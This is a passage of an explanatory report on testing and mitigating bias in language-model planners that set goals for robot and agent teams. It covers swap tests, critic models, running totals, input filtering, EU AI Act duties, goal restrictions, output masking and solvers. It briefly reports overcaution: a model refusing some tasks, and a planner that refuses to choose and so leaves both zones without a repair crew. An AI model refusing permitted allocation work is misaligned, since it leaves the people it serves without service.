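Before deployment, developers can generate thousands of goals without affecting anybody, so this is a good time to look for patterns with swap tests. They might change a resident's name to test for social bias, the order of a list to test for position bias, or the first number in the prompt to test for anchoring.

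Small differences take many cases to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of cases in which the planner gives a request top priority under each of two names, the number of cases needed for each name is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that an audit of an unbiased planner has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the audit has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For shares of 55% and 50%, the calculation is:

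n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.25) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

The audit therefore needs about 3,120 cases in total. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

| Shares to tell apart | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| 93% and 53% | 15 |
| 60% and 50% | 380 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,560 |
| 51% and 50% | 39,200 |

The first row corresponds to Claude's "janitor" answers, so the 15 pairs of texts were just about enough to detect a gap that wide, but could easily have missed a gap of 10 points. FairYield's 3,157 road scenes were enough to detect differences of 5 points or less.

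A swap test can need far fewer prompts if it compares the two versions of each situation directly. Suppose the planner's decision changes in only 10% of pairs, favouring the first name in 7.5% of all pairs and the second in 2.5%. The difference is still 5 points, but about 310 pairs, or 620 prompts, are enough to detect it.

Tests have to cover varied situations, because running one prompt 1,560 times gives a precise result for that prompt and little information about any other. Testing many details also produces false alarms. An audit of 20 irrelevant details, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the planner is unbiased. When a detail seems to matter, developers should therefore repeat the test on new situations.

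A swap test finds only the biases somebody thought to test for. To find default preferences such as excessive caution, developers have to compare the planner's goals with a reference, like the plans of experienced dispatchers.

### Testing the whole team

Inequality in the choice of goals may grow or shrink before it reaches the people the team serves. Developers can check this by simulating the planner and its agents together and measuring outcomes such as completed jobs and waiting times.

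If an auditor forced the planner in the two-zone example to alternate between zones, the planner would pass any test of its goals, but the crew would still be worse at B's jobs. By the formula above, about 97 simulated visits to each zone would be enough to detect the gap between the crew's success rates of 90% in A and 75% in B.

Finding the cause takes more work if the planner also set the goals for training. Thousands of visits by one crew can show that it serves B less well, but chance in training could be the reason. To find out, developers would need to train several crews on the planner's goals and several on balanced goals, then compare the two sets. Each trained crew counts as one observation, however many visits it makes. Training is expensive, so studies of learned teams often use few runs, such as the four in *MAESTRO*.

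Su and colleagues recommend extensive simulation before developers deploy rewards written by a language model, but they do not test this safeguard. A simulation can reveal a bias only if it includes the conditions that trigger it. For example, if all the simulated residents write their repair requests in standard English, a bias against a dialect will not appear.

### A critic that checks whether plans are possible

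Once the system is running, a program can apply simple rules to each goal. It might check that the zone exists, that the robot can reach it and that no other robot has the same job. These checks are fast and consistent, but someone has to write down in advance what makes a goal unacceptable. For judgements that are harder to put into rules, developers can use a second language model as a critic.

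Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, built a system of this kind, called SGA-ACR, for a single learning agent in the game Crafter. A large language model first reads the game's research paper and some of its code, and extracts a graph of which subgoals depend on which. Making a wooden sword, for example, requires wood and a table. During training, three smaller models then plan in sequence:

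- The actor proposes three plans, each with three subgoals and a reason.
- The critic checks the plans against the graph, ranks them and decides whether the best one needs changes.
- If it does, the refiner writes a final plan, using all three proposals and the criticisms.

The agent earns an extra reward the first time it completes each subgoal in a plan. The researchers measured its performance with a score based on its success rates for the game's 22 achievements, and removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. These are the scores after a million training steps:

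| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 17.6 |
| Refiner revises every plan | 16.7 |
| One model writes the plan, without criticism | 15.4 |
| Critic but no refiner | 15.3 |
| Random choice among the actor's three plans | 14.0 |
| Refiner but no critic | 13.9 |
| No information about the game | 13.1 |

The standard deviations range from 1.1 to 1.8, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The critic's contribution of 3.7 points is more convincing. Without the critic, the refiner revised plans with no feedback, much as in self-reflection, and the score was lower than with a single model's unrevised plans. The score was also slightly below the 14.9 of a comparable learning agent with no language model. Revising every plan didn't help either, because the refiner sometimes made good plans worse.

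Fan and colleagues argue that a model that checks its own plans "amplifies shared biases", and present separate actor, critic and refiner roles as a remedy. But all three roles use the same model, Qwen3-8B, with different prompts and information. Separating the roles may help the model focus on each task, but it would not remove a preference that Qwen3-8B shows in all three.

The critic also has no instructions about fairness. It is prompted to check that each subgoal is on the permitted list, that the agent has met the prerequisites and that the plan unlocks as many achievements as possible. It can check prerequisites against the dependency graph, but such a graph can't show whether zone B has had too few visits, because that depends on the team's past goals and the operator's standard.

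Checking feasibility could even make a bias worse. SGA-ACR calculates a subgoal's success rate by dividing the number of times the agent achieved it by the number of times a plan included it. The planning models receive these rates and favour subgoals with higher ones. In Crafter, this helps the agent progress from easy tasks to hard ones. But in the two-zone example, a critic that required a success rate of at least 80% would reject every goal for B, so the crew would never get the practice it needs there.

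### A critic that looks for stereotypes

Ullasci and colleagues, at the Politecnico di Torino, tested a critic with instructions to look for bias. They used the 15 pairs of texts in eight tasks, such as choosing adjectives for the writer, suggesting jobs and deciding whether to trust the writer with something important. Each of three models did the tasks in four ways:

- with no extra instructions;
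- with an instruction to ignore dialect and stereotypes;
- with an instruction to reason step by step about whether dialect had influenced the answer;
- in a sequence of three agents, in which one answered, a second flagged unsupported or stereotyped inferences, and a third revised the answer.

Another language model then rated the bias in each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for African American English than for standard English.

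| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instructions | 2.03 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Told to ignore dialect | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.68 | 1.95 | 0.30 |
| Answer, criticism and revision | 0.38 | 0.51 | −0.04 |

Criticism and revision gave the smallest gap for all three models. The two instructions helped Claude but not Llama. When Llama reasoned step by step, it chose janitor for 7 of the 15 African American English texts, up from 3. A prompt that reduces bias in one planner may therefore increase it in another, and developers need to test each combination of prompt and planner.

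Claude improved under step-by-step reasoning partly because it refused some of the tasks. Refusal is a sensible response to a request for insulting adjectives, but a planner that refuses to choose which of two zones gets a repair crew leaves both without one.

Some of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. The ratings varied so much from answer to answer that Phi-4 Mini's gap of 0.25 could easily be due to chance, and so could the difference between 0.67 and 0.38 for Claude. The researchers also acknowledge that the model that rated the answers may have the same stereotypes it was used to detect.

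These results are compatible with the argument that a critic can't detect a pattern from one goal at a time. The texts gave no basis for guessing the writer's job or education, so a critic could object to almost any confident answer. A planner's decision to visit zone A, however, usually has a good reason, since there is work to do there. A critic may therefore catch a planner that draws conclusions about people without evidence, but it is much less likely to catch one whose choices among acceptable options lean the same way too often.

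### Critics with the same bias and inspections after failure

A critic can strengthen a bias it shares with the planner. If the critic accepts every goal for zone A but rejects 10% of the goals for zone B as less urgent, A's share of the accepted goals rises from 60% to 62.5%. Using a model from another company as the critic helps only if its errors differ from the planner's. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

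Developers can also run a swap test on the critic by showing it identical plans for the two zones and comparing how often it accepts each zone's plans. Equal acceptance rates would mean the critic adds no bias of its own, though it would still let the planner's bias through.

Self-reflection has the same weakness, because the model that made the choice also judges it. A prompt that specifies how to divide the tasks, like the one Borah and Mihalcea used, can work, but only for a bias that somebody has already identified.

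Inspections that start only after a failure, like SAMA's, would also miss most of the bias. In 100 rounds of the two-zone example, the crew would fail 6 times in A and 10 times in B, and the inspection would not examine the other 84 rounds. If it replaced each failed goal with one for the other zone, A would gain 10 visits and B would gain 6. The ratio of jobs completed in A to jobs completed in B would rise slightly, from 1.80 to 1.83.

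SGA-ACR also makes a new plan every 100 steps and whenever the agent has achieved all three subgoals, so its critic reviews plans after successes too. Regular reviews are better than reviewing plans only after failures, but the critic needs a record of past goals to notice that one zone keeps losing out.

### Keeping count

The simplest such record is a running total of how often each zone, customer or group has received a service. An operator can compare these totals with a reference, such as each zone's share of the reported faults.

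A running total needs about 190 rounds to distinguish a 60:40 split from an even one, again with 80% power at the 5% level. If a crew sets out every ten minutes, the operator would have enough data in about 32 hours. If a crew sets out once a day, it would take more than six months, and detecting a 55:45 split would take over two years. Slow systems therefore depend more on testing before deployment.

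Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If an operator looks at the totals after every round and raises an alarm as soon as they pass the 5% threshold, even a fair planner will eventually trigger one. The operator can avoid this by checking at fixed intervals with a stricter threshold.

The totals have to measure something that matters to the people affected. Two zones might receive the same number of visits while one always waits longer, so the operator should also count waiting times. A planner could also give priority to zones that have fallen behind, as Lee and colleagues' scheduler does for software agents. This would correct the pattern without labelling any single goal as biased.

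Human approval also works better with totals. Su and colleagues suggest requiring it for changes to rewards in safety-critical systems. A person may notice a dangerous goal that a program missed, but a dispatcher who approves reasonable trips one at a time will miss the bias, just as an automatic screener does. A weekly summary by zone would be more useful, take less of the dispatcher's time, and suit systems that can't wait for a person to approve each goal.

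### Removing personal details

Instead of screening the planner's output, developers can filter personal details out of its input.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Social Bias in Large Language Models* on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, both now old models. One question describes a conversation between a cashier and a lawyer and asks which of them did very well in high school. One agent removes details that identify social groups, such as the two occupations, and a second agent, which is given no instructions about fairness, answers the filtered question.

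Across the tests, filtering and a related method reduced bias scores by up to 87.7% and accuracy by at most 6.8%. Instructions to avoid bias lowered accuracy much more in Llama. Five such prompts reduced its bias score by 65% on average, but its accuracy on questions with a clear answer fell from 86% to 54%. With one of the prompts, it answered only 4% of these questions correctly. Another prompt reduced GPT-3.5's bias by a fifth and slightly raised its accuracy, so the effect depends heavily on wording.

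The related method restores the group details but adds flattering adjectives, calling the cashier "knowledgeable" and the lawyer "friendly". This method would be a poor choice for a planner, because the planner would be acting on invented information.

Filtering fails when other details reveal what the filter removed. In an experiment by Ullasci and colleagues, the texts never mentioned ethnicity, but Claude suggested names such as Jamal and Tyrone for writers of African American English and names such as Sarah for the others. A repair planner that reads residents' messages could make the same inference even after a filter has deleted their names. Postcodes and the time of a request might also act as proxies for a person's group.

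One precaution is to convert each message into fixed fields, such as the type of fault, its severity and the time of the report, so that the planner receives no dialect. But the program that fills in the fields may itself be a language model, and it might rate the same leak as less severe when the message is in dialect. A swap test of that program would show whether it does.

Some personal details are relevant to safety. A blind pedestrian may not see a car, and a resident who depends on an electric breathing machine needs power restored first. Deleting these details would treat everyone alike at the expense of the people most at risk. But including a label can cause harm, as with the model in FairYield that rarely stopped for pedestrians described as paralysed. A better option may be to tell the planner what the person needs without the label, for example that a pedestrian will take 20 seconds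 to cross or that a home can go without power for only an hour. This suggestion is an inference, and developers would have to test whether planners handle such descriptions better.

Details removed from the planner's input may still be worth keeping for audits. To check whether disabled residents wait longer, an auditor needs to know which residents are disabled. The operator can store this information separately, where the auditor can use it but the planner can't.

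### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting harmful biases, including those that could affect people's health and safety or lead to illegal discrimination. As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I.

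Even then, the duty on bias will not apply directly to road vehicles. The EU's approval rules for motor vehicles are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, and only a few articles of the Act apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. None of those articles contains the duty on bias, so it could apply to cars only through vehicle law. Under the July amendment, member states may allow road tests that assess AI systems in vehicles against the Act's high-risk requirements, including those on bias, but they don't have to.

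The amendment also moved machinery, which can include warehouse robots, into Section B. In this case, the amendment obliges the European Commission to add matching AI requirements to machinery law, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

For digital infrastructure, the duty depends on whether the AI is a safety component. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic management or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the amended definition, a safety component is meant to prevent risks to people or property, or would endanger them if it failed. A system used only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

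A planner that divides bandwidth to save energy would therefore probably fall outside the duty, even if it consistently favoured one customer. A planner that controls traffic signals could fall within it, because a failure might cause a crash. The Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, define the category narrowly. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, they include AI in critical infrastructure only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, and exclude systems that only optimise the infrastructure.

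The rules are broader for planners that assign work to people. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the draft guidelines treat allocating tasks based on past performance as a high-risk use, such as giving shifts to the most punctual workers. Researchers also have the most evidence of social bias for this kind of allocation.

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that, under the draft guidelines, several components count as one system if together they materially influence a decision. A provider couldn't avoid the duty by presenting the planner and its agents as separate products. Having a person approve the output also doesn't by itself remove a system from the high-risk category. The guidelines are not binding, but SRD Rechtsanwälte expects authorities to follow them.

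The July amendment also makes some audits easier. It lets providers and operators of many AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Swap tests rarely need this permission because they can usually use invented people, but keeping running totals for real residents might require it. The amendment states that, for systems outside the high-risk category, the permission creates no obligation to look for bias. On a literal reading, the permission doesn't cover high-risk AI in vehicles, because the article that grants it isn't among the few that apply to those systems.

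Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. A planner released in 2027 could therefore assign work for years without its provider having to meet the duty on bias. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

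## What does restricting the permitted goals achieve?

Screening rejects a bad goal after the planner has proposed it, but an operator can also fix in advance which goals the planner may output. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes this formally. The planner draws each goal g from the language space 𝔏, which contains every phrase or sentence that could describe an intention. In practice, developers often allow only a restricted goal space G ⊆ 𝔏, a task-specific subset of valid instructions that the agents can carry out. For a repair planner, G might contain "repair pump", "refill tank" and a few dozen similar goals.

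Li and colleagues, who developed SAMA, suggested tightly restricting goals to guard against bias, but they tested only a milder restriction, and for a different purpose. They tested the list of objects on which SAMA bases its goals, and found that SAMA performed worse without it. They show the drop only in a bar chart, as a percentage of the full system's performance, without printed figures. They explain that unrestricted goals filled the policy's input with redundant wording, which made the policy harder to train, so it completed fewer tasks.

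This result suggests that a narrower goal space can help agents learn, but the experiment did not measure bias. The same language model also wrote the list, so any object it overlooked could be missing from the goals. The list also restricts which objects the goals mention more than how the goals are worded. Of the ten sample goals that Li and colleagues print for Overcooked, six are instructions to make onion soup and four are instructions to serve it, all worded differently.

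### The odds between permitted goals

Let p(g) be the probability that the planner proposes goal g, and p(G) the total probability of all permitted goals. If the system discards forbidden goals and lets the planner try again, the probability of a permitted goal becomes:

p(g | G) = p(g) / p(G)

Restricting the permitted goals doesn't change the odds between any two goals that remain. Suppose a planner proposes goal A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3, and C and D with 0.1 each. Forbidding D leaves goals with a total probability of 0.9, and dividing by that total raises A to 0.556, B to 0.333 and C to 0.111. A is still five times as likely as C. If A's lead over C was a bias inherited from the language model, the restriction preserves it and increases A's share of all goals.

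Restricting the permitted goals therefore removes a bias only if the operator can forbid the biased goals. They can forbid goals that mention a resident's ethnicity, but can't forbid visits to zone A, because the crew has work there.

Discarding goals also takes time. The planner needs 1/p(G) attempts on average, which is 1.1 in this example but 1,000 if only one proposal in a thousand is permitted. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this method the simplest that preserves the model's own odds, but considers it impractical for complex restrictions.

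Listing the permitted goals in the prompt saves attempts, but it also changes the planner's task, which may shift the odds of each goal being chosen. Changing the task can help. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to put efficiency above fairness when they had to work out an allocation themselves, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly preferred equitable allocations when they had to pick the fairest one from a menu.

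A menu can also introduce position bias. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), the results of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, varied widely with the position of the correct answer. Larger models varied less, and worked examples with step-by-step reasoning kept the bias low. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) argues that even a small position bias could make a whole team settle on whatever was at the top of a list early on, although it measured a stronger position bias in people than in models. Shuffling the menu for every request would keep any one goal from consistently benefiting from its position.

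### How the output format changes the odds

An agent's software needs goals in a format it can read, such as JSON, a text format with named fields. Developers often enforce the format by masking. As a language model generates text in short pieces called tokens, the system sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero at each step and rescales the others. According to Dang and colleagues, commercial services such as OpenAI's programming interface work this way.

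Because masking works on one token at a time, it can distort the odds between permitted goals. Suppose A is "repair pump", B is "refill tank", C is "check valve" and D is "check meter", and each word is one token. The planner begins with "check" 20% of the time, since both C and D start that way. If D is forbidden, the planner can still begin with "check" because C is permitted, but the only permitted next word is "valve", so C receives D's whole share.

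| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| D discarded, planner tries again | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 0% |
| D masked | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% |

In this case, the distortion from masking narrows the gap, making A only 2.5 times as likely as C. If D had shared its first word with A rather than with C, A would have become six times as likely as C. Neither change depends on which repair is needed.

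The effect can be much larger in practice. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had to complete a line of code for calculating the rank of a matrix. The model gave a probability of 57.44% to a command that no longer existed in the current version of the software, 19.21% to the correct replacement, and only 0.20% to a command for a different calculation. Because this wrong command began like the outdated one, masking raised its probability to 57.70%, while the correct command rose only to 20.12%. The odds went from 96 to 1 in favour of the correct command to almost 3 to 1 against it.

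*AdapTrack* reduces this distortion by letting the system go back and choose a different beginning when most of the likely continuations are forbidden. Dang and colleagues generate many partial outputs in parallel and reweight them, and *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) proposes a lighter correction. All three methods aim to restore the model's own odds, which would make A five times as likely as C again. They correct the distortion caused by how the goals are spelled, but don't remove the bias inherited from the model.

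Just asking for a format can also change a model's choices. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked models for one-word answers to 31 prompts with many equally good answers, such as naming a tree. When asked to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 41% of the time in ordinary chat and 64% of the time in JSON. Enforcing the JSON format as well as asking for it made almost no further difference.

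Most models changed little between chat and JSON. Only six of the 44 showed a significant shift individually, and the most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories. But particular answers could change completely. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never answered "cerulean" in chat and always did in JSON. If planners' goals behave like these answers, a swap test in chat could miss a bias that appears in JSON, so developers should test in the format the working system uses.

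A required format can lower the quality of decisions too. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic questions. Requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by 1.6. The request alone barely affected the accuracy of three newer commercial models. Letting a model reason freely first and format its answer afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy, so planners should probably work in that order.

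### Limits on numbers and checks on plans

Developers can write a goal template with slots and limit what goes into each slot, instead of listing every goal. *PIP-LLM* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated warehouse robots. The team's only available action is to move a quantity of one product from one shelf to another. The quantity must be above zero and can't exceed what the first shelf holds or what the second has room for.

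Numeric limits block extreme amounts. If a network slice needs 30 MHz and the operator caps it at 33, a planner that anchors on 40 can waste at most 3 MHz. The cap doesn't correct a bias within the permitted range, so a planner can still request 33 MHz every time.

The slots for names also need limits. Shi and colleagues tried two instructions with misspelled product or shelf names, and the success rate over ten runs was 80% for one and 70% for the other. In some runs, the language model treated "prodcut3" as a new product instead of recognising it as product 3.

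Unlike templates, formal checks cover the whole plan. In PIP-LLM, the language model translates an instruction into PDDL, a formal planning language, and a planning program works out the steps. A debugger checks the syntax, a verifier checks the solution, and the model gets up to four rounds to correct any faults. In a household simulation with GPT-4o, removing both checks lowered the success rate from 93% to 68% on tasks with several parts, from 87% to 43% on tasks for robots with different abilities, and from 68% to 32% on vague instructions.

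These checks block plans that can't work or that don't achieve the stated goal. Like screening, they would not detect a planner that always serves zone A first.

### Leaving the allocation to a solver

A more direct way to prevent biased allocation is to take that step away from the language model. PIP-LLM's team plan names no robots. A solver, which is a program that finds the best solution to a mathematically defined problem, chooses them for each subtask:

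minimise max cᵢxᵢ, then Σ cᵢxᵢ, subject to Qx ≥ Y

Here xᵢ is 1 if robot i takes part and 0 if it doesn't, and cᵢ is the robot's total travel distance. Q contains the robots' skills and Y the skills that the subtask requires. Suppose the robots have to lift two units of weight. Robots 1 and 2 can lift one unit each and would travel 4 and 6 metres. Robot 3 can lift both units but would travel 7 metres. The solver picks robots 1 and 2 because their longest trip is shorter than robot 3's, even though they travel 10 metres in total. The formula puts balance between robots ahead of total distance, which is a design choice.

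When Shi and colleagues let the language model, rather than the solver, allocate the subtasks, the success rates stayed the same, but the longest distance travelled by any robot rose by 21% to 23%. The solver also blocks several biases. It receives only distances and skills, so a robot's name or title can't affect the allocation.

Other biases remain. The language model still chooses the goals, and the solver may pick the first robot on the list whenever two are equally suitable. The solver can also preserve the effects of past bias. If a robot has had little practice at other tasks because a planner kept assigning it to cleaning, its low skill rating for those tasks is accurate, and the solver will keep passing it over.

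*RobotFleet* (Gupta, Asbery and colleagues, 2025) compares a solver with GPT-4 for allocating tasks to robots. The solver minimises the largest number of tasks that any robot receives. In four of six comparisons, the robots spent less time idle with the solver, for example 42.9% compared with 68.1%. In the other two, they spent less time idle with GPT-4, and the results varied considerably between runs. The solver counts tasks rather than effort, so it treats three long tasks the same as three short ones. If no allocation meets all the requirements, the system assigns tasks to the robots in turn, which keeps the numbers even but doesn't guarantee that each robot can do its tasks.

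Both solvers divide work among robots. An operator who wants them to treat the people they serve fairly has to add a constraint about those people. *RideSkill* (2026), a system for assigning shared rides, has related explicit parameters: an income-based fairness budget and a fairness strength.

The effect of such a constraint depends on how much difference it allows. In the two-zone example, the crew completes 90% of its jobs in zone A and 75% in zone B. Over ten rounds, the expected number of completed jobs is 0.90 n_A + 0.75 n_B, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of visits to each zone. A solver that maximises this total without a constraint sends the crew to A all ten times. If the operator requires the numbers of visits to differ by at most two, the solver uses the full tolerance and chooses six visits to A and four to B, which is the same 60:40 split that the biased planner produced.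 Requiring equal numbers would remove the difference and reduce the expected total only slightly, from 8.4 jobs to 8.25.

In this design, the language model only translates people's requests for the solver. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) describes a system that turns a wish, such as finishing a job early, into a weighted preference. The solver guarantees the best schedule for those weights, but the guarantee covers only the problem as translated. In *Automatic MILP Model Construction for Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Scheduling* (2025), a small model with extra training wrote four kinds of constraint correctly every time, but got deadlines and maximum time intervals right in only 70% of cases. If such mistakes were more common for requests in a dialect, residents who use that dialect would get worse service even if the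 solver made no errors. A swap test of the translation could reveal this.

### Hints instead of commands

Developers can also let the agents depart from the language model's advice. *HCRMP* (Chen, Leng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for a single simulated car. The paper reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided hallucinations in only about 58% of its outputs on driving-related tasks. The language model therefore gives hints to a learned driving policy, which steers, accelerates and brakes.

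One kind of hint describes the scene in 13 numbers, four for the traffic situation and nine for where the most important road users are. The policy receives these numbers together with camera images, the road layout and the car's own motion. The other kind consists of weights for aims such as safety, comfort and efficiency. For each aim i, the system estimates the advantage A_i(s, a), which is how much better action a is in state s than the policy's usual behaviour. Training uses the weighted sum:

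A(s, a) = Σ λ_i · A_i(s, a)

The language model sets the weights λ_i, which add up to 1. To keep them stable, the system gives the model the three most relevant passages from a collection of traffic rules and standards. If the model doesn't return weights in time, the system reuses those from the most similar past situation.

In ordinary overtaking and merging, HCRMP completed an average of 92% of test drives without a major violation, compared with 74% for a policy trained without a language model. Chen and colleagues also ran deliberately dangerous tests, such as one with a pedestrian hidden from view. HCRMP collided in an average of 32.3% of these, 11.4 percentage points less than VLM-RL, a system that gets its reward from a vision-language model.

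The policy depends on the hints. In one of the dangerous scenarios, the full system had a collision rate of 31%, compared with 60% for a version without the scene description. Chen and colleagues argue that the policy can learn to counteract wrong hints, but they did not test it with deliberately wrong or biased ones.

This argument is plausible for the scene description. If the language model often overlooks a pedestrian, the pedestrian is still visible in the camera images, and the policy can learn from collisions that the description is unreliable. The argument is much less plausible for the weights, because they define what counts as good driving. Suppose braking has an advantage of +1 for safety, −2 for efficiency and 0 for comfort. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is +0.3, and training encourages braking. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the sum is −0.3, and training discourages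 it. The policy could not learn from that sum that the second set of weights was wrong. Hints can therefore limit the damage from errors about the scene, but a consistent preference for speed or caution can still affect how the car drives.

### What a restriction can cost

A list of permitted goals written in advance may omit one that is needed later. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, a car may have to turn around, but a planner that can only wait, proceed or change lanes has no suitable goal. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) measured a similar problem in programming. Rules that wrongly excluded parts of the TypeScript language pushed models towards programs they would otherwise rarely write, and fewer of the programs worked correctly. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that PIP-LLM needs a predefined set of actions and assumes that the robots' surroundings don't change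 unexpectedly.

One remedy is to let the planner choose asking a person for help as a goal. Operators would have to monitor how often it does so, since some models hand most of their decisions to a person, as GPT-4.1-mini did when business goals conflicted with rules. Operators can also record the goals the system discards. The discarded share is 1 − p(G), and a sudden rise would suggest the situation has changed in a way the list of permitted goals doesn't cover.

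Qi and colleagues mask actions that don't suit the current goal, but they note that strictly following the language model's guidance isn't always best, so they vary the mask's strength during training. It has no effect at the start, is strictest 40% of the way through and has no effect again in the last fifth. This schedule suits a game, but an operator who forbids a goal for safety reasons wouldn't want the ban to expire.

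Restrictions can also introduce the biases of the people who write them. *StaffPro* (2025), a system for scheduling staff, lets supervisors forbid particular workers from doing a task. Its scheduler enforces the ban whether it reflects a missing qualification or a supervisor's prejudice. PIP-LLM accepts similar exclusions for robots. Omissions can be unfair too. If the list of permitted goals leaves out a type of repair that only zone B needs, B will get worse service even if the planner isn't biased toward either zone.

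The strongest argument for written restrictions is that people can read, test and dispute them, which is much harder with a preference spread across a model's parameters. A solver's fairness rule, for instance, is an explicit formula, but the people affected still need access to it and some way to change it. One such rule might let the number of visits to zones A and B differ by at most two. This looks neutral until residents of zone B learn that the solver always gives the extra visits to zone A.
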